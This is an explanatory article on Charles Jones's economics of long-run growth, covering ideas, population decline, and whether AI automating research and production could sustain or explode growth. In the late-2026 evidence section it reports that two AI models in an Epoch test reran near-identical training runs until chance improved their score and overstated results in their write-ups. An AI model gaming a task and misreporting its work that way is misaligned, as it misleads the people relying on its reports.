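# Charles Jones on AI, population and the future of economic growth

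## How growth depends on the number of people, and what happens when there are fewer

Charles "Chad" Jones, an economist at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, studies why incomes rise over the long run. He asks what happens to income growth when the number of people looking for new ideas stops increasing, and whether artificial intelligence could look for them instead.

Growth theory starts from the fact that income per person in the United States has grown by around 2% a year for about 150 years. Even the Great Depression was only a temporary departure from this trend. Jones explains the trend with semi-endogenous growth theory, which holds that long-run growth in income per person is proportional to growth in the number of researchers, and so ultimately to population growth. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022), a review article, is the fullest statement of the theory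 for other economists. A companion article, *The End of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022), considers what happens when the population shrinks.

### Why more people make everyone richer

The theory rests on a 1990 paper by Paul Romer, who later won the Nobel Prize for it. Romer argued that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a tool. A firm that wants to give a million workers a computer each must buy a million computers, but a spreadsheet program has to be written only once for all of them to run it. In *The past and future of economic growth*, a lecture at Oxford, Jones (2021) used a friend's example: only one of two people can eat an apple, but a billion people can use calculus.

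A company can double its output of phones by building a second factory with the same machines and the same number of workers as the first. It does not have to design the phone again. Doubling the machines and workers therefore doubles output even with no new ideas, and if the stock of ideas grows too, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Because everyone can use the same ideas, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person. When a population doubles, it needs twice as many machines to keep each worker as productive as before, but it can keep using the ideas it already has.

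The only other ingredient is that ideas come from people. In its simplest form the model has two equations:

Y = A · L

growth rate of A = R · A^(−β)

Y is the output of goods, A the stock of ideas, L the number of workers who make goods and R the number of researchers. A fixed share of the population does research, so R and L both grow at the population's yearly rate, n. (The full version has two more exponents, one for how strongly ideas raise output and one for researchers who duplicate each other's work. Both equal 1 here.)

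The parameter β, the difficulty of finding ideas, measures how quickly a given percentage gain in productivity gets harder to achieve as knowledge grows. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers would keep productivity growing at a constant rate for ever. If β is above zero, each further 1% gain takes more research than the last.

The long-run growth rate follows in a couple of steps. For A to grow at a steady rate, R · A^(−β) has to stay constant, which means that R and A^β must grow equally fast. R grows at rate n, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Income per person grows at the same rate as A, so

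g = n/β = γn

where γ, the degree of increasing returns, is 1/β. It is the percentage by which long-run income per person rises when there are 1% more researchers. With β at 3, γ is one-third, and doubling the number of researchers eventually makes everyone about 26% richer. That is a single gain, however large. Growth that never stops needs a number of researchers that never stops growing.

The equation describes all the countries that produce ideas, taken together, because ideas cross borders. Jones does not think that Luxembourg grows because of its own inventions, or that Kenya's growth depends mainly on its own birth rate.

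Jones doubts that better researchers could substitute indefinitely for more researchers. He accepts that education makes people more productive, but only by a roughly fixed amount. If each year of schooling adds 5% and everyone gets twenty years of it, researchers become more capable than untrained workers and then stay at that level. For quality to grow without end, each generation would have to learn more per hour at school than the one before, in exact proportion to how much its parents knew, and Jones sees essentially no evidence of that. Populations can grow this way because people reproduce in proportion to their numbers.

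### The evidence that ideas get harder to find

The argument so far depends on β being above zero. The main evidence comes from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who compared research effort with the productivity gains it produced. If β were zero, growth should rise in proportion to research effort, so twenty times the researchers should mean twenty times the growth rate. Jones reports that the effective number of researchers behind US growth has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output not explained by the amounts of capital and labour used, has been flat or falling. That pattern fits a β of about 3.

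Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years, shows the same thing in one industry. Chip density grew by a steady 35% a year from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start. Research effort therefore had to grow by about 6% or 7% a year to sustain 35% growth, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of about 0.2. This is the lowest value that Bloom and his colleagues found, compared with around 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields.

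The direction of these results is more certain than the size of β. Estimates of β for chips and soybeans differ widely, and the estimate for the whole economy depends on who counts as a researcher. Most measured research is in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of American workers, and official figures usually leave out the effort of starting a new kind of firm.

### Where America's 2% came from

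If long-run growth is γn, where γ is one-third and n, the population growth rate, is 1% a year, it should be about 0.3% a year. Actual growth has been 2%. Jones explains the difference by splitting US growth since the 1950s into its sources.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Rising education | 0.5 | Time at school cannot exceed a lifetime |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot pass 100% |
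| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share cannot pass 100% |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | Gains end when everyone has the right job |
| Population growth | 0.3 | No limit within the model |

The education figure is the growth in Americans' schooling multiplied by its effect on pay. Average schooling rose by a little under one year per decade, from 4 years in 1900 to 13 at the century's end, and each year of schooling raises pay by 5% to 7%. The employment figure reflects women's entry into paid work, which helped to raise the employed share of the population from about 55% to about 62%. Subtracting both figures from 2% leaves 1.3 percentage points of TFP growth.

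Part of that remainder comes from a decline in discrimination. Jones noted at Oxford that 94% of American doctors and lawyers were white men in 1960, compared with around 60% now. He and three co-authors estimated that making better use of the talents of women and Black Americans added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. He uses that number provisionally and admits that economists are far from agreeing on it.

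The remaining growth, about 1 percentage point, comes from ideas. Jones assumes γ = 1/3 and works backwards to find its sources. With that value, research must grow at 3% for ideas to grow at 1%. The workforce grew at 1%, so the share of people doing research must have grown at 2%. One-third of the point therefore comes from population growth and two-thirds from rising research intensity.

More than 80% of the growth of the past seventy years came from changes that must eventually end. Only the 0.3 percentage points a year from population growth can continue forever. Incomes double in 35 years when they grow at 2% a year, but would take more than two centuries to double at 0.3%.

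When growth will slow is much less certain than where it will end up. Jones allows that the temporary sources of growth might last another 50 or even 100 years. Once they stop, growth in his model slows quickly. With β at 3 and ideas growing at 1% a year, his formula implies that growth in ideas would fall halfway to its long-run rate in about 29 years. Some of the slowing has already begun. Americans born in recent decades get no more schooling than those born in the 1970s. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 but by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018, and growth slowed similarly across the rich countries of the OECD. The slowdown almost disappears when China and Russia are included (3.2% to 3.0%), though nobody knows how much Chinese research in those years was catching up and how much was producing new ideas.

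### Larger returns and missing Einsteins

γ is the least certain number in this calculation. Jones assumes a value for γ and infers the growth of research intensity from it, so a different γ would fit the same history. If the share of people doing research, properly measured, had not risen at all, population growth would account for the entire percentage point of idea growth, and γ would be 1.

Some studies do point that way. Costas Arkolakis, Sun Kyoung Lee and Michael Peters used European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 and got values from 0.7 to 1.3. Peters alone used the resettlement of expelled Germans in West Germany after the Second World War and got 0.89. Jones suspects that such comparisons give values that are too high, because a region that gains people may also draw activity away from its neighbours, and that part of the gain cancels out nationally. His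 suspicion is reasonable, but he has not shown that it accounts for the difference, and in his lecture he gave a range from a quarter to 1 or even 2. If population grows at 1% a year, a γ of 1 puts long-run growth at 1% a year, so growth would halve instead of falling by five-sixths.

The other reason for optimism is that so few people do research. The world has more than 7 billion people and, by OECD figures, fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two in every thousand people. Jones calls the search for untapped talent "finding new Einsteins". China and India each have more than a billion people, compared with about a billion in the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, but until recently both were too poor to employ many of them in frontier research. Women are another neglected source of talent. They made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and still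 less than 12% in 2016. Jean-Felix Brouillette, then a doctoral student at Stanford, estimated that removing the barriers they face could raise US growth by up to 0.3 percentage points a year over a century. A child's surroundings also matter. Among American children with the same maths scores, girls and those from poor neighbourhoods meet fewer inventors and are less likely to become inventors themselves.

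Jones imagines the number of researchers tripling, or even rising sevenfold. With γ at one-third, this would raise long-run income by 44% or 91%. If half the effect came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. He told his Oxford audience he was surprised the numbers were not bigger. The increase would not make up for the half a percentage point a year that education used to add to growth.

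A higher γ would change this conclusion too, because if γ were 1, tripling the number of researchers would eventually triple income. But this would be a one-time gain, spread over many decades. A larger pool of talent delays the point at which growth depends on population alone, and a higher γ raises the growth that each 1% of population growth supports. If the population has stopped growing by then, neither keeps the growth rate from falling towards zero.

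### When the population shrinks

If the number of people merely levels off, incomes in the model still rise without limit, only ever more slowly, because a constant number of researchers goes on finding things. A falling population is a different matter. Let the number of researchers decline by a rate η each year. Research effort then shrinks while ideas go on getting harder to find, and Jones shows that the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling:

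A* = A₀ · (1 + βg₀/η)^(1/β)

A₀ is today's stock of ideas and g₀ is its current growth rate. If g₀ is 1% a year, the population falls by 1% a year and β is 3, the bracket comes to 4 and its cube root is 1.59. Income per person then levels off about 60% above today's level. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, the same evidence implies a β of about 2, and income levels off about 90% above today's level.

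Half of the 60% gain would come in roughly the first fifty years, by which time the population would have fallen by nearly 40%. With a constant population, income would rise by the same 60% after a century and keep growing.

In what Jones calls the Empty Planet result, after a 2019 book on population decline by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson, living standards stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero. In the opposite case, which he calls the Expanding Cosmos, population and living standards both keep growing. The dividing line is the replacement rate of about 2.1 births per woman, which keeps a population constant but which families have no reason to consider when deciding how many children to have.

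The result holds even if ideas don't get harder to find. In the older endogenous-growth models of Romer and others, β is zero, and a constant population produces constant growth forever. But if the population declines by 1% a year, the growth rate also shrinks by 1% of its value each year. If growth starts at 1%, income eventually levels off at about 2.7 times today's level. Economists who disagree about β can therefore still agree that growth in these models eventually ends if the population keeps falling, and differ only about the level at which income stalls.

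Fewer people might have more machines and land each, and some economists have built models in which this keeps incomes rising. Jones answers that machines wear out by 3% to 5% a year or more, whereas populations shrink by perhaps 1%, so capital per person would not keep rising. Land does not wear out, but one person with a whole planet to himself would not be very rich. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that knowledge is never lost. If knowledge decayed at a steady rate, living standards would eventually fall.

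In Jones's model, governments should try to raise the birth rate, but they can act too late. Parents in the model choose how many children to have out of affection for them, and ignore the ideas those children may have, which would benefit everybody. A planner who counts those ideas wants more births. But as the population shrinks, the stock of knowledge keeps rising, so one more person can add proportionally less to it. Past a certain point the addition is worth so little that even the planner's best path leads to a shrinking population and stagnant incomes. In Jones's main example, where the population falls by 0.5% a year, that point comes when TFP growth has dropped to 0.1% a year. By the model's equations, an economy that starts with 1% TFP growth would take about 240 years to get there, so the risk comes more from a delay of centuries than from one of decades. The result also depends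 on how policies are judged. Jones uses the welfare of a family line that values both its consumption and its numbers, and he grants that economists have no settled way to weigh people who would exist under one policy and not under another.

### What demographers expect

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% in the projections made ten years earlier. Women worldwide have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and the average is below 2.1 in more than half of all countries.

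Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect world population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN does, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). They conclude that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility as of 2026, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and found that country-specific trends now drive the decline; 219 of these trends point downwards, and none is levelling off.

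Neither peak by itself implies a decline as steep as the 1% a year in Jones's example. The UN's figures for the end of the century amount to a fall of about 1% in total. But some countries already have birth rates low enough to produce the steeper decline if the whole world adopted them. If generations are thirty years apart, a world that settled at 1.7 births per woman, the average in high-income countries in the late 2010s, would eventually shrink by about 0.7% a year. At 1.5 births, it would shrink by about 1.1% a year, and Italy, Spain and Japan were already below 1.5. Because growth depends on the number of researchers, the rich countries, where fertility fell first, count for more than their share of the world's population.

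At the end of the 2022 article, Jones stresses that the Empty Planet is a possibility to study, not a forecast. Death rates might fall so far that the population grows despite low fertility, or evolution might come to favour groups that have many children. He also suggests that automation and artificial intelligence could improve our ability to produce ideas enough to keep living standards growing while the population declines. The R in the equation for ideas would then no longer have to stand for people.

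## Can machines replace people as researchers?

In his 2022 review, Jones treats artificial intelligence as a continuation of automation, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do. Assembly lines and forklifts did this in factories, and computers and DNA sequencers did it in laboratories. Jones applies a model of factory automation to research to see what happens if machines also take over the search for ideas.

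### Zeira's model of tasks

The economist Joseph Zeira published the factory model in 1998. Making goods involves many tasks. Before automation, a task needs labour; afterwards, capital (machines, buildings, computers) does it instead. If the economy divides its workers and machines sensibly among the tasks, output is

Y = A · K^α_G · L^(1−α_G)

where K is the amount of capital and α_G is the weight of automated tasks in producing goods. If α_G is one-third, 1% more capital raises output by a third of 1%.

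In this model, a new idea raises output first by making existing workers and machines more productive, and again when people invest part of the extra output in more machines. In the long run, capital grows as fast as output, and income per person grows at the growth rate of ideas divided by (1 − α_G). If ideas grow by 1% a year, income per person grows by 1% with no automation, by 1.5% when α_G is one-third and by 2% when it is one-half.

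A century of automation should therefore have made American growth faster and raised the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, but for most of the twentieth century it did neither. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain this by adding new tasks to the model. If people invent work for themselves as quickly as machines take over the old work, α_G stays the same. In the 2019 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones assume instead that tasks are weak links, all of them essential, so spending shifts towards whatever people still have to do. In the 2022 review, Charles Jones keeps Zeira's simple version for research because it shows the possibilities most easily.

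### When machines find ideas

Research also consists of tasks, such as searching the literature, running experiments and analysing data. Let α be the weight of the tasks that machines do. The equation for ideas becomes

growth rate of A = K^α · R^(1−α) · A^(−β)

Goods still come from people alone (Y = A · L). The change creates a feedback loop in which new ideas raise output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines help find more ideas.

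The long-run growth rate follows from adding up the growth of each part. Capital grows as fast as output, which is g for income per person plus n for population. Machines therefore add α(g + n) to the growth of research effort, and people add (1 − α)n. The total is n + αg. For growth to be steady, this must equal βg, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. So

g = n/(β − α)

Automating research has the same effect on growth as making ideas easier to find, because it subtracts α from β. As long as α is smaller than β, machines multiply the effect of population growth, n, but do not replace it, so economic growth still falls towards zero if the population stops growing.

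Once α reaches β, no steady growth rate exists. Jones describes this as a singularity, in which growth keeps speeding up until knowledge and income become infinite at a finite date, "assuming that is possible". In his example β is 2/3, so growth explodes once machines do two-thirds of research, even if people still do the other third.

Jones states the condition as α ≥ β, but the result is milder when α equals β. The growth rate is then proportional to population, so it rises for ever as the population grows, yet income remains finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion. They reserve Type II for a true singularity, which here requires α to be greater than β.

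### What the formula implies for the whole economy

The β of 2/3 is only an illustration. For the whole American economy, β is about 3. Since α cannot be more than 1, automating research alone can never cause an explosion, even if machines do all of it.

It could if machines also made the goods. Each idea then adds more to output, and so pays for more research machines. The condition for explosive growth becomes

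α/(1 − α_G) ≥ β

which is what Aghion and colleagues found, in different symbols. With β at 3, it holds when both shares reach 75%, since 0.75 divided by 0.25 is 3. The figures below are not Jones's own. They come from putting a β of 3 and population growth of 1% a year into his equations, and they assume that the ratio of capital to output stays constant.

| Weight of automated tasks | Long-run growth if only research is automated | Long-run growth if research and goods are both automated |
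|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33% a year | 0.33% a year |
| 25% | 0.36% | 0.50% |
| 50% | 0.40% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 0.43% | 5.0% |
| 75% | 0.44% | Explosive |
| 100% | 0.50% | Explosive |

Handing all research to machines raises long-run growth from 0.33% to 0.50% a year. Incomes would double in about 140 years instead of about 210.

Having machines do all the research also would not keep income growing if the population shrank. In the earlier example of a population that falls by 1% a year, income would level off at 1.73 times today's level if machines did all the research, instead of 1.59 times. Growth would still stop because fewer workers make fewer goods, and therefore fewer research machines.

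The table's last column looks very different, but the economy is far from the part where growth explodes. In Zeira's model, α_G equals capital's share of income, which is about one-third. Even if machines did all the research, α_G would have to double to two-thirds before growth exploded. A shrinking population would raise the threshold further. If the population fell by 1% a year and ideas initially grew by 1% a year, both shares would have to pass about 80%, because machines would have to make up for the missing people as well as the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

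These thresholds depend heavily on β, which economists have hardly measured. The highest γ from the study of European immigration is 1.3, which Jones suspects is too high. It implies a β of about 0.77, so automating 77% of research would be enough for an explosion, even if people still made all the goods. The difference between "never" and "at 77%" comes entirely from the value of β.

β might also be different for machines. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that people have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier of their field, and an AI that can absorb far more of what is already known might escape this. The other is that researchers find the easy ideas first, like anglers fishing out a pond. Better anglers would not put more fish in it. Estimates of β combine both causes, so they cannot show how much of the difficulty would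 remain if machines did the searching.

### When machines do everything

If machines do all the tasks in both goods and research, growth explodes whatever the value of β. The two equations become

Y = A · K

growth rate of A = K · A^(−β)

Machines now build machines, and each new idea makes them multiply faster. However hard ideas become to find, the number of machines eventually grows faster than the difficulty. The growth rate of ideas ends up proportional to the stock of ideas. If that rate starts at 1% a year, the stock would reach twice its original size after 50 years and four times after 75, and would become infinite after 100. People no longer appear in either equation, so population growth or decline makes no difference.

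No real economy can have infinite income, and Jones considers what would happen if there were a best possible idea. Machines would find it in a finite time, and productivity would reach its maximum. Output would still grow at a constant rate, because machines would keep building more machines. Jones compares this to the plot of a science fiction novel in which machines invent everything there is to invent and then fill the universe.

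If machines can make every good, economic growth can continue even with a fixed stock of knowledge, provided that this knowledge lets machines build new machines faster than the old ones wear out. Jones's Empty Planet result assumes that making goods still takes human labour.

Aghion and colleagues also describe how very fast invention could remove the incentive to do research. Firms pay for research because a new product earns profits until a better one replaces it. Suppose each invention has one step that machines can do and another that needs people. If machines finish their step almost instantly, the next product arrives before the last one has earned anything, so firms stop paying people to do research and growth tapers off. The argument applies to research that private firms fund for profit. A government could pay for the human step, and the problem disappears if no human step remains.

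### A century of better research tools

Jones himself raises the main historical objection, which is that machines have been taking over research tasks for a hundred years or more, with lasers, computers and the internet among the results, yet growth in the United States has not risen. In slides for a July 2022 lecture, he listed as one of the key unanswered questions why growth is slowing when automation has gone on for 150 years.

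One reply is that growth might have slowed sooner without the new tools. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but Jones's figures make the reply plausible. In his account of American growth, research effort, total output and capital all grew by about 3% a year. If researchers and machines grow at the same rate, shifting weight from one to the other in the equation for ideas has no effect. It would have an effect only once the number of researchers grew more slowly than the number of machines, and in the United States that slowdown began in the early 2000s. The lack of acceleration is therefore only weak evidence against the model, but it doesn't support the model either.

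The pessimistic side of this reply is that AI may simply be the latest great invention to keep growth at 2% for a while longer, as Jones (2025) allowed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a lecture with the same title as the 2019 chapter.

The lecture also offered a more hopeful reply, based on the pace of automation. If research tasks are weak links and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining ones each year, the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as adding researchers. A steady pace of automation supports steady growth, as in the past, and a faster pace could raise it. But with β at 3, it could not raise growth by much. If people still make the goods, a faster pace cannot lift long-run growth above the 0.5% that comes with full automation, because research then runs short of machines instead of people.

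Long-run growth rates leave out the one-time gain from a sudden increase in research effort, which could be very large. Jones imagined billions of virtual research assistants, each working a hundred times faster than a person. Even one billion of them would do the work of 100 billion human researchers, about ten thousand times as many as the world has now. With γ at one-third, that increase would eventually make people about 20 times richer, equivalent to a century and a half of growth at 2% a year.

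### AI and research in late 2026

In 2022 Jones wrote that replacing people in all tasks "seems quite far-fetched", though he noted that many AI experts saw a real chance of it within a century. By the 2025 lecture he thought AI could raise growth rates substantially over the next 25 years. Since then, researchers have begun to measure how much AI contributes to AI research and development.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic, with access to internal data, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential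 RSI in 2027*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its assessors found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

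A test by the research group Epoch AI shows that there was still a large difference between helping researchers and replacing them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how Epoch asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training an AI. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen this method.

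OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models still could not match the human method, even though it was probably in their training data.

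This was a single task, and although Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", they stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. Epoch found a similar shortfall the following month when it gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

AI has done better in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong, and one example concerns the theory of explosive growth. The 2019 chapter included a proof that partial automation of both goods and research can produce a singularity. The economist Phil Trammell found that the proof's last step was wrong and supplied a correct proof. In the margin of his copy, Jones also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, an older model than either of those in Epoch's first test, and calls it "elegant".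 Trammell had already established the result, but the model managed a proof that three economists had got wrong.

In Jones's terms, this evidence suggests that α is rising quickly in AI research and mathematics but is still below 1. It does not establish α for research in general, much of which involves laboratories, clinical trials and fieldwork, and it is barely relevant to α_G. Aghion and colleagues point out that even if an AI improved itself without limit, output need not explode, because making goods also takes physical work. For output to explode, the AI would have to speed up invention in physical tasks too. The thresholds in the table assume that a large amount of one task can make up for too little of another. Jones and Tonetti drop that assumption and find that growth still accelerates as machines take over research and the production of goods, but remarkably slowly.

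## Why tasks that still need people slow the acceleration

In 2026 Jones turned from whether automation could make growth explode to how long that would take. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) argues that growth may well rise above its historical 2%, but that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks. The calculations behind this argument are in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026), a preliminary working paper with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. Its numbers have changed with each version. The March 2026 version contains the method and the historical results, and Jones showed newer simulations in a talk that May.

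### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti, unlike Zeira, treat tasks as weak links. Every task is essential, and the tasks done worst limit total output however much the others improve. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea in 1993, partly inspired by the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle.

The amounts of the different tasks combine into output as follows:

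Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

Yᵢ is the amount of task i, Σ adds up the terms for all tasks, and ε, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When ε is below 1, the exponent inside the brackets is negative, so a task's term shrinks as its amount grows. If the amount of one task is unlimited, its term vanishes, but the other terms remain and keep the total finite.

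Jones and Tonetti set ε at 0.3. At that value, if two tasks are equally important, doubling one raises output by 25%, and doing an unlimited amount of it raises output by only 35%. If ε were 1, as in Zeira's model, doing an unlimited amount of one task would make output infinite.

Their evidence that ε is below 1 comes partly from computers. A modern chip has tens of millions of times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and computers are everywhere, but computing has become far cheaper. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Since 2000, the fall in price has outweighed the growth in use, as we would expect if ε is below 1.

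This does not show whether ε is 0.3 or 0.7, and the share also depends on how many new uses businesses find, as its rise in the 1990s shows. The value of 0.3 is the average from one review of studies on how easily firms replace labour with capital. Two other recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti regard such estimates as upper limits for ε, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks.

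### What unlimited machines would add

Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed. GDP would be larger by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1−ε))

The table applies this formula to software, which is about 2% of American GDP, and to larger parts of the economy.

| ε | Gain from software (2% of GDP) | Gain from a third of GDP | Gain from half of GDP |
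|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Workers earn around two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work that a person could do remotely on a computer, so they count all such work as a third of GDP. In the published essay, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones instead has AI replace half of all economic inputs and gets a gain of 19%, which matches an ε of 0.2.

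These gains are small partly because displaced workers stay idle in the formula. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already doing them, the gain at an ε of 0.3 would be about 48% by the same equation, instead of 19%. That would still be a one-time gain, equal to about twenty years of growth at 2%.

Jones sees the same pattern within single jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and if machines take over three-quarters of a job, the remaining quarter can become more valuable. Wages fall when machines can do the whole job, as Jones expects for Uber drivers.

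### What seventy years of automation did

To find out how much automation had contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti studied American private business from 1950 to 2023. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper than a person. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine goes on improving faster than a person would have. This gives

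TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income × machines' lead)

The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year. The baseline includes people's own improvement and every other source of productivity growth.

To separate the two parts, the authors needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks. No official statistics record this, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could do. They also asked it how far businesses had automated each one in different years. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

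Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. As machines take over tasks, workers can concentrate on the ones that remain, and with ε at 0.3 this effect alone adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. That leaves a baseline of −0.1% a year, so people seem to have become no better at the tasks they kept. (Official TFP figures already exclude the effect of education.) TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share of income averaged 35%, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people. The gap was at least 3 points in every industry examined, and 9.5 points in computers.

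These leads are minimums if firms tend to automate the tasks in which labour is most expensive. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

The paper also calculates what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while their existing machines kept improving. The machines would have become extremely good at a fixed list of tasks, but the tasks still done by people would have held back growth. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of reaching 42%, and at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared.

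These results depend on estimates from Deep Research, which Jones and Tonetti called the key "weak link" in the January version. If the true automation rate was half as high, the machines' lead in private business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline explains nearly all of TFP growth. In the software industry, machines then improve more slowly than people. Changing ε matters less. With ε at 0.1, the lead is still 2.2 points and the lost growth is 57%. The finding that automation drove most American growth thus relies on a language model's estimates of details such as how much of the painting in car factories was done by machines in 1957. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the estimates vary.

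### Two simulations of the future

To make their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add the production of ideas to their model. New ideas improve machines a great deal and people a little, and firms automate more tasks as machines improve. A fixed share of output pays for research, so automating the production of goods also automates research. This creates the same feedback loop as in Jones's earlier models, but with weak links. They assume the population grows by 1% a year throughout.

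In one simulation, AI continues past patterns, and machines improve at the rate Jones and Tonetti measured for business as a whole. Growth rises from 2.0% in 2020 to 2.3% in 2040, 2.6% in 2060 and 3.0% in 2080, according to Jones's May slides. Income per person in 2060 is only 15% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. The effect over the next decade or so lies between two estimates they cite. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.7 points.

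In the other simulation, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.7%, passes 7% by 2030 and reaches 13% by 2040, when income is 3.2 times what it would have been on the old trend. Growth was slower in the March version, at just under 10% in 2040, but income still became infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always needed people. The starting rate of 4.7% is already more than twice the American trend. Growth had not jumped like that by 2020, so the dates are better read as years after such a jump.

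In both simulations, the final outcome depends on the last few tasks. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which the authors put at 0.5% a year. In the intermediate case, which is the baseline, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If AI continues past patterns, growth looks the same in all three cases for about 75 years, so observing it over the coming decades would not show which outcome to expect.

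### Whether population growth still matters

In the intermediate case, the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number they call Φ. Suppose a larger population raises output by 1%. Spending on research also rises by 1%, the resulting ideas improve machines and lead to more automation, and output eventually rises again, by Φ%. That increase pays for further research, and so on. If Φ is 0.95, the successive gains of 1%, 0.95%, 0.90% and so on add up to 20%. One point of this reflects the extra people, and the other 19 make everyone richer. Long-run growth in income per person is therefore

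g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

If AI continues past patterns, Φ is 0.95. With population growth of 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19% a year. Reaching that rate would take an extremely long time, because each round of the loop adds almost as much as the last, so the gains take many rounds to build up.

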